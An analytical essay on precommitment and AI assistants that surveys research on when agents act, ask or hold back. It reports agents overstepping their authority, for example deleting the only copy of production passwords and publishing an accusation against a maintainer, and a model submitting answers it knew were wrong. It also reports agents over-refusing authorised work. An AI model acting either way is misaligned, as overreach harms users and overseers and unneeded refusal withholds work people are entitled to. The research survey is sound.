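The philosopher Bruno Verbeek sets out Elster's definition of commitment. Let *A* be the options a person would have later if they did nothing now, and *B* the options they would have after binding themselves. They have committed themselves if *B* contains only options from *A*, but not all of them. Ulysses, for example, could sail home or steer towards the Sirens, but once he is tied up he can only sail home.

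A plan to sail home would have left Ulysses free to steer towards the Sirens. Verbeek explains that Elster thought a plan wasn't enough because he defined preferring *x* to *y* as choosing *x* when offered both. By that definition, once the song makes Ulysses prefer the Sirens, he will steer towards them, whatever he planned. Other philosophers argue that a rational person can stick to a plan that conflicts with their current preferences. If they are right, reminding a user of an earlier decision may sometimes be enough, whereas on Elster's view a reminder helps only if it changes what the user wants.

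By Elster's definition, an assistant that drops a rule on request provides no commitment. Even one that refuses to drop it withholds only its own help, because the user can still open the shop's website and buy the headphones. Such a refusal is closer to an example in Schelling (1978), *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, in which smokers who carry no cigarettes can still smoke, but have to go to the trouble of scrounging them from other people.

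The assistant also has to be able to keep the rule. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with assistants that promise things they can't do. The paper's instructions for one such assistant explain that the assistant runs again only when the user writes, and must save anything it promises to remember. An assistant like this could refuse an order at 12:40 if it had saved the rule, but it couldn't check at midnight whether the user was shopping elsewhere.

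Binding oneself isn't always sensible, even for someone who knows they will be tempted. Laibson (2015) models a person deciding whether to impose a deadline on their future selves. This person predicts their own behaviour perfectly and can commit with almost no expense or effort, but should still do so only if they would do better with the deadline than with the freedom to choose when to do the task. A midnight rule that prevents £30 of regretted purchases a month isn't worth having if it also makes the user miss £40 of bargains they would have been glad to buy.

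### Which self should the assistant obey?

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. An assistant has the same problem when a user's instructions at midnight conflict with those given at noon.

Schelling says people in this position behave as if two selves took turns in command, with no higher self to decide between them. His main example comes from a film of *Moby Dick*, in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab understands what is at stake and begs them not to do it. Schelling first thought the sailors were obviously right, since he would have thanked them afterwards. He then noticed that he was judging the pain when he wasn't about to feel it, just as he only wrote about getting out of bed when he was awake. He concluded that he couldn't work out whether Ahab's life was worth the pain, and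 was only taking sides.

Schelling reports that Elster chooses between a person's conflicting selves by treating the one that plans ahead as authentic. Typically only one self plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which thinks only about the present episode. This approach fits the midnight shopper but works badly for someone with anorexia, who may plan carefully to eat less than they need. An assistant shouldn't help enforce that plan merely because the user made it in advance.

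In *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, Schrage (2026) argues that an agent can be perfectly faithful and still serve the wrong principal, because it sides with whichever version of the user is typing. He proposes that users write a charter for their agents, which would have authority because they wrote it explicitly, after reflection, and at some distance from temptation. His sample charter for a finance chief tells the agent, "You may not treat my latest instruction as automatically superior" to earlier, deliberate commitments.

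An assistant can check these conditions more easily than it can identify a true self. It may know that the user set the midnight rule on a Sunday afternoon and explained why. But reflection doesn't guarantee a good decision. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. An assistant that held Huck to his considered principles would have made him behave worse.

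### When the later self knows more

The main objection to binding oneself is that one may later learn something that would have changed the decision. Schelling imagines a man who arranges to pay a penalty if he smokes, then discovers that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. People also commit themselves to experiences they can't yet imagine, as when a patient who has never felt the pain of an operation tells surgeons to ignore any later pleas to stop.

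One reply is that a request to break a rule often gives the assistant no new information. Ulysses warned his crew that he would beg to be untied, so they learned nothing new when he did. Suppose the midnight shopper asks to break the rule on 22 nights a year and would stand by the purchase the next morning on only two of them. A request with no reason given then has about a 9% chance of being one the shopper will stand by. If the shopper adds that their flight has just been cancelled and they need a hotel, the assistant can confirm this from the airline's email and book a room. Because it can check reasons like this, an assistant can safely make exceptions that Ulysses, relying on a rope, could not.

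Schrage suggests asking what has changed. In his example, a finance chief has told an agent to flag any contract renewal with a price increase of more than 5%. At 11 p.m., she tells it to push one through anyway. The agent records the conflict and brings it to her attention, without complying or refusing. The charter also says that for important decisions the agent should ask whether she has changed an assumption, a criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off, rather than just ask her to confirm. This would expose a decision made only to clear the queue. But she will still be tired when she answers unless the renewal waits until morning.

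When a user rejects a goal that an AI adviser attributes to them, Lang says the adviser may have misunderstood them, their values may have changed, or they may be making excuses. A lapsed vegetarian who says "I never cared about that" is pointing to a misunderstanding, while "I no longer care about that" suggests a change of values. Either could also be an excuse. Lang thinks the adviser should support the user's considered values by default, and require better reasons for a sudden, large and poorly explained change than for a small one with an obvious motive. If the user didn't give good reasons, the adviser could decline to revise its picture of their values, but it couldn't veto what they did.

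This seems right for an adviser that helps people think about their values. It is less suitable for an assistant enforcing a shopping rule, because articulate users can produce good reasons at any hour, while a user who explains things badly might have an excellent reason and still fail to persuade the assistant. Waiting until morning treats both users the same way.

Schelling also worried that if people can make binding promises, employers, parole boards or spouses may force them to. A controlling partner, for example, could insist that someone tell their assistant never to book solo trips for them. An assistant should therefore let users cancel such rules privately, and it shouldn't enforce any rule that prevents them from leaving or getting help.

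### How much binding people want

People have good reason to distrust their later selves about some things. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people said they failed to resist the temptation to watch television, check social media or use other media 76% of the time, compared with 35% for shopping and 30% for alcohol. Hundreds of apps and browser extensions are now available to help, many of which block distracting services.

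Strict tools for limiting screen time generally reduce it more, but they frustrate people, who may stop using them. Weak ones are easy to ignore. Lukoff and colleagues also describe research on HabitLab, a tool that let users choose how hard it would be to waste time. Users tended to start with difficult settings and gradually move to easier ones, while still expecting to return to the difficult ones.

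Lukoff and colleagues tested a compromise. In their survey of 606 American YouTube users, about half were trying to change how they used it or planned to within a month. The researchers then gave 46 people who wanted to change three versions of a YouTube app, each for a week. One opened with recommendations, one opened with a search box, and the third let users switch between the two. Being able to switch gave people a greater sense of agency, more satisfaction and a better match with their goals. So a commitment that people can undo in a second can still be useful, perhaps because it changes what they see first. But three weeks is too short to tell whether they would have drifted towards the easier version, as HabitLab's users did.

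People seem equally reluctant to bind themselves when they write rules for AI agents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a user study in which participants set most of their rules to "ask". The agent then asked them during the task, and they approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. The paper calls permission a "commitment-design problem" as well as a problem of learning what people prefer. That may overstate how much participants wanted to commit, since some probably wanted to decide case by case. But an "ask" rule protects people only as well as their judgment when the agent asks.

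AI help with setting goals can also weaken commitment. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) found that people who used more elaborate chatbots felt less committed to their goals and less inclined to act on them. The paper advises chatbots to preserve users' autonomy and help them find a suitable goal before working out the details. Some users may have realised while working out the details that they had never much wanted the goal, and an assistant that had already bound them to it would have served them badly.

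Advance rules look more effective when the agent has to resist a temptation from a company. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 openly available models on cancelling subscriptions on simulated websites that offered a discount or a pause instead. When the user had ruled out such offers beforehand, agents accepted none in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, they accepted 58 discounts and 110 pauses in the same number of attempts, and three small models accounted for nearly all of these. The user never asked to drop the rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would hold users to it.

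### "Forget the midnight rule"

Suppose a user set the midnight rule last month after several purchases they regretted. At 12:40 a.m. they write, "Forget the midnight rule and order those headphones, £180." The assistant could respond in at least five ways.

| Response | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Order at once | The user's freedom to change their mind | The rule never prevents anything |
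| Remind them why they made the rule, then obey | The same freedom, with a chance to reconsider | A moment's irritation, and many impulses will survive it |
| Wait until 9 a.m. and ask again | The earlier decision, while the user keeps the final say | Purchases that can't wait |
| Ask a friend the user has named | The earlier decision, with someone to recognise a real emergency | The friend's sleep and the user's privacy |
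| Refuse | The earlier decision | Any chance to respond to new facts, and perhaps the user, who may shop elsewhere |

A delay works best for the headphones order. Schelling notes that legislators use delays similarly, such as by requiring two readings of a bill. In a 1984 paper, he recommends that people give themselves notice before a relapse and let themselves withdraw that notice. The assistant could reply, "I'll ask you about the headphones at nine," and order them if the user still says yes.

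Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on four things: the chance *p* that the user would regret the purchase, the share *s* of regretted purchases that a delay prevents, the harm *h* of a regretted purchase, and the cost *c* of delaying one they still want. The assistant should wait if

*p* × *s* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If *s* is 50%, *h* is 20 and *c* is 1, the assistant should wait whenever the chance of regret is above 9%. If waiting would do much more harm, with *c* at 50, it should wait only when that chance is above 83%. For the traveller with the cancelled flight, *c* is high and the airline's email shows that regret is very unlikely, so the assistant should book the hotel immediately. The rule was about impulse shopping, so it shouldn't be applied to a stranded traveller.

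A reminder makes sense when the purchase can't wait but the assistant can't confirm the reason for it. It works best in the user's own words, such as "You asked me to stop you because of the £400 you spent in March." A friend may judge better than the assistant, but friends have their own interests, and few people want a friend to hear about every late-night purchase. Involving a friend is probably best for large sums, and only if both people have agreed to it.

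It is hard to justify an assistant refusing outright to give up the midnight rule when the user asks. Schelling points out that in 1982 US law gave people no way to make a binding promise to themselves. Someone could check into a weight-loss camp and ask the staff to keep them there, but the staff had to let them go when they asked to leave. The person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it, so people can always release themselves from promises they make to themselves. In any case, a user can get rid of an assistant that will never give up the rule.

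The assistant's response to a changed instruction should also depend on whether the user is asking it to do less or more. When a user says "stop", the assistant loses authority and should stop at once. When they say "forget the rule", they are asking it to do more, and it can wait without taking any action they oppose. A precommitment that requires action is therefore harder to enforce. If the user has said, "Send my brother £50 whenever I skip the gym, even if I object," the assistant would have to spend their money while they told it not to. It would be better for the brother to hold the £50 from the start.

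### Advance directives in psychiatry

Psychiatry has a much more serious version of this problem. Schelling describes a proposal to let patients authorise a psychiatrist in advance to commit them to an institution if they refuse treatment they need during a later episode of illness. People often call such an arrangement a Ulysses contract. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser analysed the proposal in 1982.

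A patient who has been through several episodes may know better than anyone what they will say during the next one, and why others should ignore it. But enforcing a contract the patient signed in advance means locking up someone who objects. Schelling notes that this conflicts with constitutional rights such as the right to travel, so it could be wrong to allow such contracts even if they would benefit the patients who sign them.

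He also considers how a person might get out of a binding contract of this kind. If someone screams to be released, there must be an inspection to find out why. If they only want the cigarettes they agreed to go without, the authorities can certify that the contract is working as intended. An unforeseen emergency is different, so the person enforcing the contract shouldn't be the only one to decide whether an objection counts.

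This is a useful precedent for assistants, although the stakes are usually far lower. A user who sets a strict rule could also say what would override it, such as a medical problem or a cancelled journey, and who can confirm that this has happened. An assistant isn't trained as a psychiatrist and can't examine anybody, so it shouldn't use an old instruction to override someone's objection to treatment.

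### How standing permissions go out of date

A standing permission can become outdated even if the user never changes their mind. Suppose a user let the assistant book refundable fares under £300 because they visited a client in Madrid every month. A year later the client is gone, but the permission still covers a flight to Madrid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authorization decay, in which a permission that was valid when given becomes stale, excessive or unclear as circumstances change. An expiry date only partly solves this, because the task may end before the permission does.

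Users can limit a permission by purpose, number of uses or total spending as well as by date. A permission for "up to £300 a trip for the Madrid project, at most twice a month" would have ended with the project. The assistant can also check with the user when something relevant changes, for example when the client's name disappears from the calendar.

Checking a standing permission too often brings back the work it was supposed to save, and may lead users to approve everything permanently. Suppose a permission has a 3% chance of going out of date each month, an outdated one wastes 20 minutes a month, and reviewing it takes two minutes. Reviews and waste together then take about 2.3 minutes a month with monthly reviews, 1.6 with quarterly reviews and 3.4 with yearly ones. For a permission that could do serious damage, frequent reviews are still a poor substitute for asking each time. *Intelligent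 AI Delegation* (2026) reserves default standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse.

When a user cancels a permission, some agents that rely on it may not be told. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent later in the work may carry on as if the user still consented. If the travel assistant has passed the booking to an airline's agent, it needs to cancel the permission there too.

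Assistants also have trouble remembering which instruction is current. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four models with four simulated users over 99 sessions representing four months. Each user had preferences about how the assistant should behave, such as when to act without asking, and changed five of them after something went wrong. With the best of four memory systems, the models chose the right setting both before and after a change in only 25% of cases on average. This rose to 98% when the researchers told the models the current preference, so the models mainly had trouble learning and remembering it. In Liu's tests, where the prompt listed dated preferences, an older conflicting entry hardly increased mistakes. Dating every instruction and keeping the current ones where the assistant always sees them should therefore help.

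An assistant can also apply an instruction to situations the user never considered. In the memory tests, one user asked the assistant to deal with personal tasks one at a time. The assistant's notes recorded this as a general rule, and three of the four models then applied it at work, where the user wanted something else. When a user's personal and work preferences differed, the models using this memory system applied one in place of the other in 27% of cases.

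Agents sometimes stretch their authority much further than that. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a software project that rejected a coding agent's contribution because AI had written it. The agent then looked up the volunteer who maintained the project and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Its permission to contribute code didn't cover this, and no user would have thought to forbid it.

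Rules can't anticipate every such case, so the assistant has to consider what the permission was for. A £280 fare that is "refundable" only as airline credit meets the wording of the user's permission, but the user may have wanted to be able to get their money back. The assistant should ask once and record the answer with its reason: "Credit is fine for Madrid, because I go there every month." When the Madrid trips end, the assistant will know that the exception should end too.

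## How well current agents judge when to ask

An assistant needs judgment to work out what a permission was for and to notice when it should stop and ask. Researchers published several tests of this judgment in 2026. Some found that agents often do things nobody asked for, while others found that agents delay work they are clearly allowed to do.

### Judging a proposed action

*DelegationBench*, which Pochampally released in October 2026, covers both kinds of mistake. It has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. A model has to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Most of the scenarios belong to 48 matched pairs, in which only one feature is supposed to change. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes either moving a thumbnail to the Trash or deleting it permanently. Twelve pairs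 test each of four features: whether the action can be undone, whether the user asked for it, how serious a mistake would be, and whether other people will see the result.

Three computer science students labelled every scenario independently, and ten models judged each one five times. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often, choosing the majority's response 73.4% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B came last with 50.6%, only slightly above the 46.3% it would have scored by always acting.

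To find out how much such scores mean, Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule. It requests information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact, asks permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule matched the students' answers on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, whereas the models shifted away from acting, as intended, in 22 to 34 of them. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, which gave it an unfair advantage, but the result still shows that a method can score high while ignoring whether a deletion is permanent.

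Responding to more pairs isn't necessarily better, however. The students' own votes moved in the intended direction in only 20 pairs.

Of scope, stakes, reversibility and effects on other people, the models responded most strongly to scope. In one pair of cases, the agent proposes moving a meeting to 3 p.m. after the user has either requested the move or only asked for a review of calendar conflicts. Across the scope pairs, the rate at which models acted was 78 to 100 percentage points lower when the user hadn't requested the action. The students were less strict, and most of them would still have acted in 8 of the 12 cases that went beyond the request.

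Depending on the model, agents acted 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was made irreversible, and up to 65 points less often when the stakes were raised. Raising the stakes didn't change how often Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted, although it was the model that agreed with the students most often. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs testing stakes or reversibility also differed in some other way. Whether other people would see the result made little difference to any model, but most of the students would have acted in all of those cases too.

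The models' answers also depended on how Pochampally asked the question. Across five equivalent formats, such as a menu of options or a short policy, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of acting changed by as much as 52.5 points, while Claude Opus 4.8's changed by only 4.2.

The students' answers are a weak standard for judging any of this because the students disagreed with each other. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios and had no majority on seven. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.54 on whether to act at all and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one student on 78% of scenarios and with another on 53%. A model that disagrees with the majority may therefore still suit some users well.

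### Asking less when doing the work

Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. This time the models saw no proposed action, and they could ask the user a question instead of acting. The table gives the results for all ten models as percentages. The middle columns compare the models' judgments with the students', and the last two show how often each model asked permission when judging the 48 scenarios and how often it ended with a question when carrying them out.

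| Model | Agreed with students | Acted when most students wouldn't | Held back when most would act | Asked when judging | Asked when working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4 | 20.2 | 29.0 | 47.5 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9 | 25.3 | 23.5 | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7 | 36.5 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5 | 40.3 | 20.9 | 23.3 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4 | 43.8 | 22.0 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
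| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0 | 41.5 | 22.3 | 24.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7 | 38.5 | 26.7 | 23.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1 | 54.8 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5 | 55.3 | 23.5 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6 | 58.8 | 25.8 | 10.0 | 0.4 |

Every model asked less often when it was doing the work than when it was only judging what to do. In its judgments, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite seemed to ask too much, since it held back more often than any other model when most students would have acted. But it hardly asked at all when it was doing the work.

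Safer choices probably explain little of the drop. Some of it could be harmless, because a model that chooses its own action can pick a safer one, such as moving a file to the Trash, and then has less reason to ask. But two reviewers who checked a sample of the calls to the proposed tool estimated that about 95% matched the proposed action.

The two settings differ in several ways, and the experiment can't show which differences matter. One plausible explanation is that the judging prompt brings up permission, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has to think of it unprompted.

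When a model did ask, Pochampally replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model then acted after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission. It did so much less often when its question offered alternatives or mixed permission with a request for information. Only a third of questions about timing led to action, since a yes doesn't answer a question like "Shall I send it now or on Friday?"

Models did far better when they had a written rule to follow. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite applied plain-language policies with 97.3% to 100% accuracy, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. They also made the correct decision at all 17 decision points adapted from a retail customer service test. This is encouraging for users who write standing instructions, provided the instruction clearly covers the case. "Ask before deleting anything permanently" should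 work better than a vague one such as "Ask me about anything important."

### Noticing that a fact is missing

*DelegationBench* includes 12 scenarios that lack a necessary fact, such as a request to move "the final report" when two files have that name. All ten models asked for the missing fact every time. But in the file example, they were told about both files. In longer tasks, an agent may not discover the problem until it is well into the work.

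Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 software and database tasks that leading models could usually solve, then removed, contradicted or made vague three to five facts in each. For example, a database question might refer to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Reviewers checked that an agent couldn't guess the missing facts or find them elsewhere.

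The agent can ask questions of a simulated colleague, played by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The colleague supplies a missing fact only if the question targets it, and otherwise answers "irrelevant question." The agent can find most of the gaps only by exploring. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database questions but not look at the databases, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 63% when it could look.

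The researchers measure the quality of an agent's questions with Ask-F1, an F1 score like the one Matsnev used. If *P* is the share of questions that target a gap, and *R* is the share of gaps the agent asks about, then

Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each uncover a different gap. It has found 80% of the gaps, but only 8% of its questions were useful, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

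The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first when it was given all the facts and then when it had to ask for them.

| Model | Database: all facts | Database: had to ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Software: all facts | Software: had to ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87 | 5 | 18.8 | 72 | 3 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86 | 17 | 28.7 | 64 | 2 | 37.9 |
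| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 34 | 52.7 | 88 | 7 | 41.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 38 | 62.0 | 69 | 12 | 28.2 |

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6 questions, but fewer than half were useful. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong, even though it could have asked for help. It did this in 8 of 20 database failures that the researchers attributed to pursuing the wrong goal or making something up.

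These pass rates make the models look worse at asking than they were, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. Suppose a model has an independent 62% chance of asking about each of four gaps. It will ask about all four in about 15% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 38% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 found 62% of the gaps in the database tasks and solved 38% of the tasks. Every task in the benchmark is also missing information at the start, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model asks when it doesn't need to.

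Newer models do far better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking, as it stood on December 5, 2026, includes these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.3 |

The ranking's scores are unlabeled, but they appear to be the percentage of 300 tasks solved, which fits the numbers and their error margins. They may not be comparable with the April results, since Scale Labs earlier gave Claude Opus 4.6 a combined pass rate of 24%. Within the ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 scored twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6. Two hundred of the tasks are public, so some models' training data may include them, and the ranking doesn't show how many useless questions each model asked. Even so, the best agents no longer usually fail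 when they have to ask for missing facts.

### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can know that a fact is missing and still exceed its authority. *AuthorizationBench*, which Pochampally summarises, turned 44 real cases of agents overstepping into 286 tasks. Across four models, agents acted without authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressure than when an attacker had planted instructions in what they read. Agents that asked the user first overstepped less.

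Coding agents often change the wrong thing or do too much, and vague instructions are a common cause of these mistakes. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a software project. They wrote each instruction in 32 ways, varying how clearly it stated the goal, how precisely it named the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared system. The share of runs with these mistakes ranged from 27% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code to 46% for DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode. The paper's headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% is higher because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted.

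Naming exactly what to change made the biggest difference. Across all the agents, 68% of actions were correct and within bounds when the instruction did this, compared with 9% when it used a phrase that could fit several things, such as "the old one." The agents acted about as often when a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%).

Agents also asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but not as the possible damage grew. Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as "Which branch?" When a dangerous command has a clear target, the agent has all the facts and has to realise that it needs permission.

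Coding agents overstep even on ordinary requests that they could complete safely. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a request to tidy a folder that contained two junk files, two project files and an old backup holding the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything. Because the junk was gone, a test that checked only whether the task was finished would have counted this as a success.

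Across 500 such scenarios, the software around the model mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed more tasks on average across the models, 74.8% compared with 69.9%, though its results exclude runs that timed out. In a sample of 50 runs, the automatic checks flagged every case that a human reviewer considered overeager, but about a quarter of the flags were false alarms.

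Telling an agent what it is allowed to do can make it overstep much less often. In 76 hand-picked scenarios, an explicit statement of scope reduced overstepping in Claude Code from 15.8% to 3.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 17.1% to zero with GLM-4.6. In a larger and more varied set of scenarios, the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

*SNARE* (2026) reports overeager behaviour in 19.5% of harmless coding tasks, across 20 combinations of agent and model. The paper shows four agents' responses to a request to migrate a database, and all four exposed production passwords. But the researchers adaptively generated the scenarios to provoke such behaviour, so the result is better evidence that these failures are easy to find than of how often a typical user would encounter one.

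### Holding up authorised work

In other tests, agents look far too cautious. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) showed models an action that an agent was about to take at work, along with the available evidence. The models had to either allow the action or hold it for a person, and asking a question counted as holding. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, they held authorised work 28.1% of the time and allowed unsafe work 1.0% of the time. The rate of wrongful holds ranged from 10.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80.4% for GPT-5.4 nano, both with reasoning switched off. The rate was 20% to 24% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 30% to 32% for GPT-5.5, depending on the reasoning setting.

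Some scenarios come from real scandals. In one, a benefits agency is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal check has found unlawful. All 30 combinations correctly held the notices. In the reversed version, the agency has one notice for one person, and signed checks confirm its legal basis, the person's records and the fairness of the procedure. Twenty-four of the 30 combinations still held the notice.

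The size of the problem depends on details of the test. In 17 scenarios, the software added a warning flag because of a keyword match. One of these was a properly checked credit limit increase, which every combination held. Without those 17 scenarios, the rate of wrongful holds falls to 19.4%. The instructions also list external, sensitive and costly actions as ones that may need a person's approval, and a debt notice fits that description even when every check has passed. Models did 35 points better on the famous incidents than on the reversed versions, but this gap shrinks to about 4 points with labels from three independent raters.

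Even so, models are also too cautious when they carry out the work themselves. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, built 1,000 sets of four related tasks:

- ordinary work that the agent is allowed to do;
- permitted work that looks risky;
- forbidden work that looks routine;
- openly harmful work.

GPT-5.5 avoided 99.5% of the forbidden actions that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided 99.9% and completed 40.4%, while Kimi K3 avoided 99.5% and completed 58.7%.

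A comparison of two versions of one model suggests that agents failed permitted tasks mainly because of caution rather than incompetence. The standard Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, while an "uncensored" version completed 90.2%. But the uncensored version avoided only 66.4% of the forbidden actions, compared with 97.4% for the standard one, so making a model less cautious in every situation isn't a good solution.

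### Why the tests seem to disagree

The results conflict partly because *SteerBench-Work* has a model judge whether an action should go ahead, while the tests of coding agents measure what an agent does when nobody raises that question. All ten models in *DelegationBench* asked less often when they were working than when they were judging, so a judging test will tend to make an agent look more cautious than it is in use.

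But this can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues found excessive caution in agents that were working. The models in *DelegationBench* were only judging, but they chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most students wouldn't have acted, compared with 1.0% wrongful approvals in *SteerBench-Work*.

The choice of cases probably matters as much. In *SteerBench-Work*, many of the actions that models should hold resemble well-known disasters, and the ones they should allow often look alarming until you read the evidence. The tests of overreach mostly use everyday requests, such as tidying a folder, where a detail makes the action dangerous. An agent that judges actions by how they look will be too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others, for example by holding a thoroughly checked debt notice and deleting the only copy of a password file.

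Pochampally's 24 scenarios provide some evidence against this explanation. They varied risky wording and actual consequences separately, for example by pairing each of "permanently delete" and "remove" with both a disposable cache file and a finished thesis. On average, the consequences affected the models at least as much as the wording did. But the scenarios were short descriptions that stated the important fact, whereas the agent tidying the folder had to consider for itself what an old backup might contain.

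### Building and training agents to ask

A developer can change how often an agent asks by changing the software the model runs in, without retraining it. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex software and 10.5% in OpenCode. In OpenCode, it more often described what it would do and then stopped without asking a question. The researchers suspect that the Codex software makes asking an obvious option, although they didn't test this separately. The model also affects how often an agent asks. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both Claude Code and OpenCode, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7% of runs.

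Yang and colleagues instead trained a small add-on that leaves the agent's main model unchanged. Just before each action, it revises the agent's reasoning to account for what the agent has learned during the task. Across ten combinations of model and software, the add-on raised completion of permitted tasks that look risky by an average of 18.2 points, with gains in all ten. It also improved avoidance of forbidden actions that look routine by an average of 5.4 points, though avoidance got worse in two of the ten. Paying closer attention to the evidence can therefore make an agent both more willing to do permitted tasks and better at avoiding forbidden actions.

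Training the model itself to ask also works. Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also gained the share of gaps it had found, so finding three out of four added 0.75.

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that training raised a model's Ask-F1 by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model also solved more tasks. Training on only one kind of task improved the model's questions on the other kind too, though by less. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general skill of recognising what it couldn't work out alone. That is plausible, but they tested it on only 30 new tasks of each kind, and every task had missing information.

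The reward also includes only a small penalty for useless questions. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, so the model still gains points overall if it asks five useless questions for every useful one. That would annoy most users, though not a simulated colleague, so an agent trained for everyday use would need a larger penalty, preferably one that varied with how busy the user was.

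## The defaults companies set and how people use them

A developer that trains an agent to ask questions has to decide which ones are worth asking. OpenAI publishes part of its answer in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the eighth version on 29 October 2026. As models take more consequential actions, OpenAI wants them to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

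The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). These are aims, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

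### Which rules a user can change

Every principle in the Spec has one of five levels of authority. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, explains them:

- **Root:** no instruction in a conversation can override the principle.
- **System:** OpenAI sets it according to the product or the user's age, and developers and users can't change it.
- **Developer:** companies that build on the model can change it.
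- **User:** the user can set it aside with an explicit instruction.
- **Guideline:** the context can be enough to set it aside, even if nobody mentions it.

OpenAI wants as many principles as possible to be guidelines, so that users have plenty of freedom and the model doesn't overprotect them.

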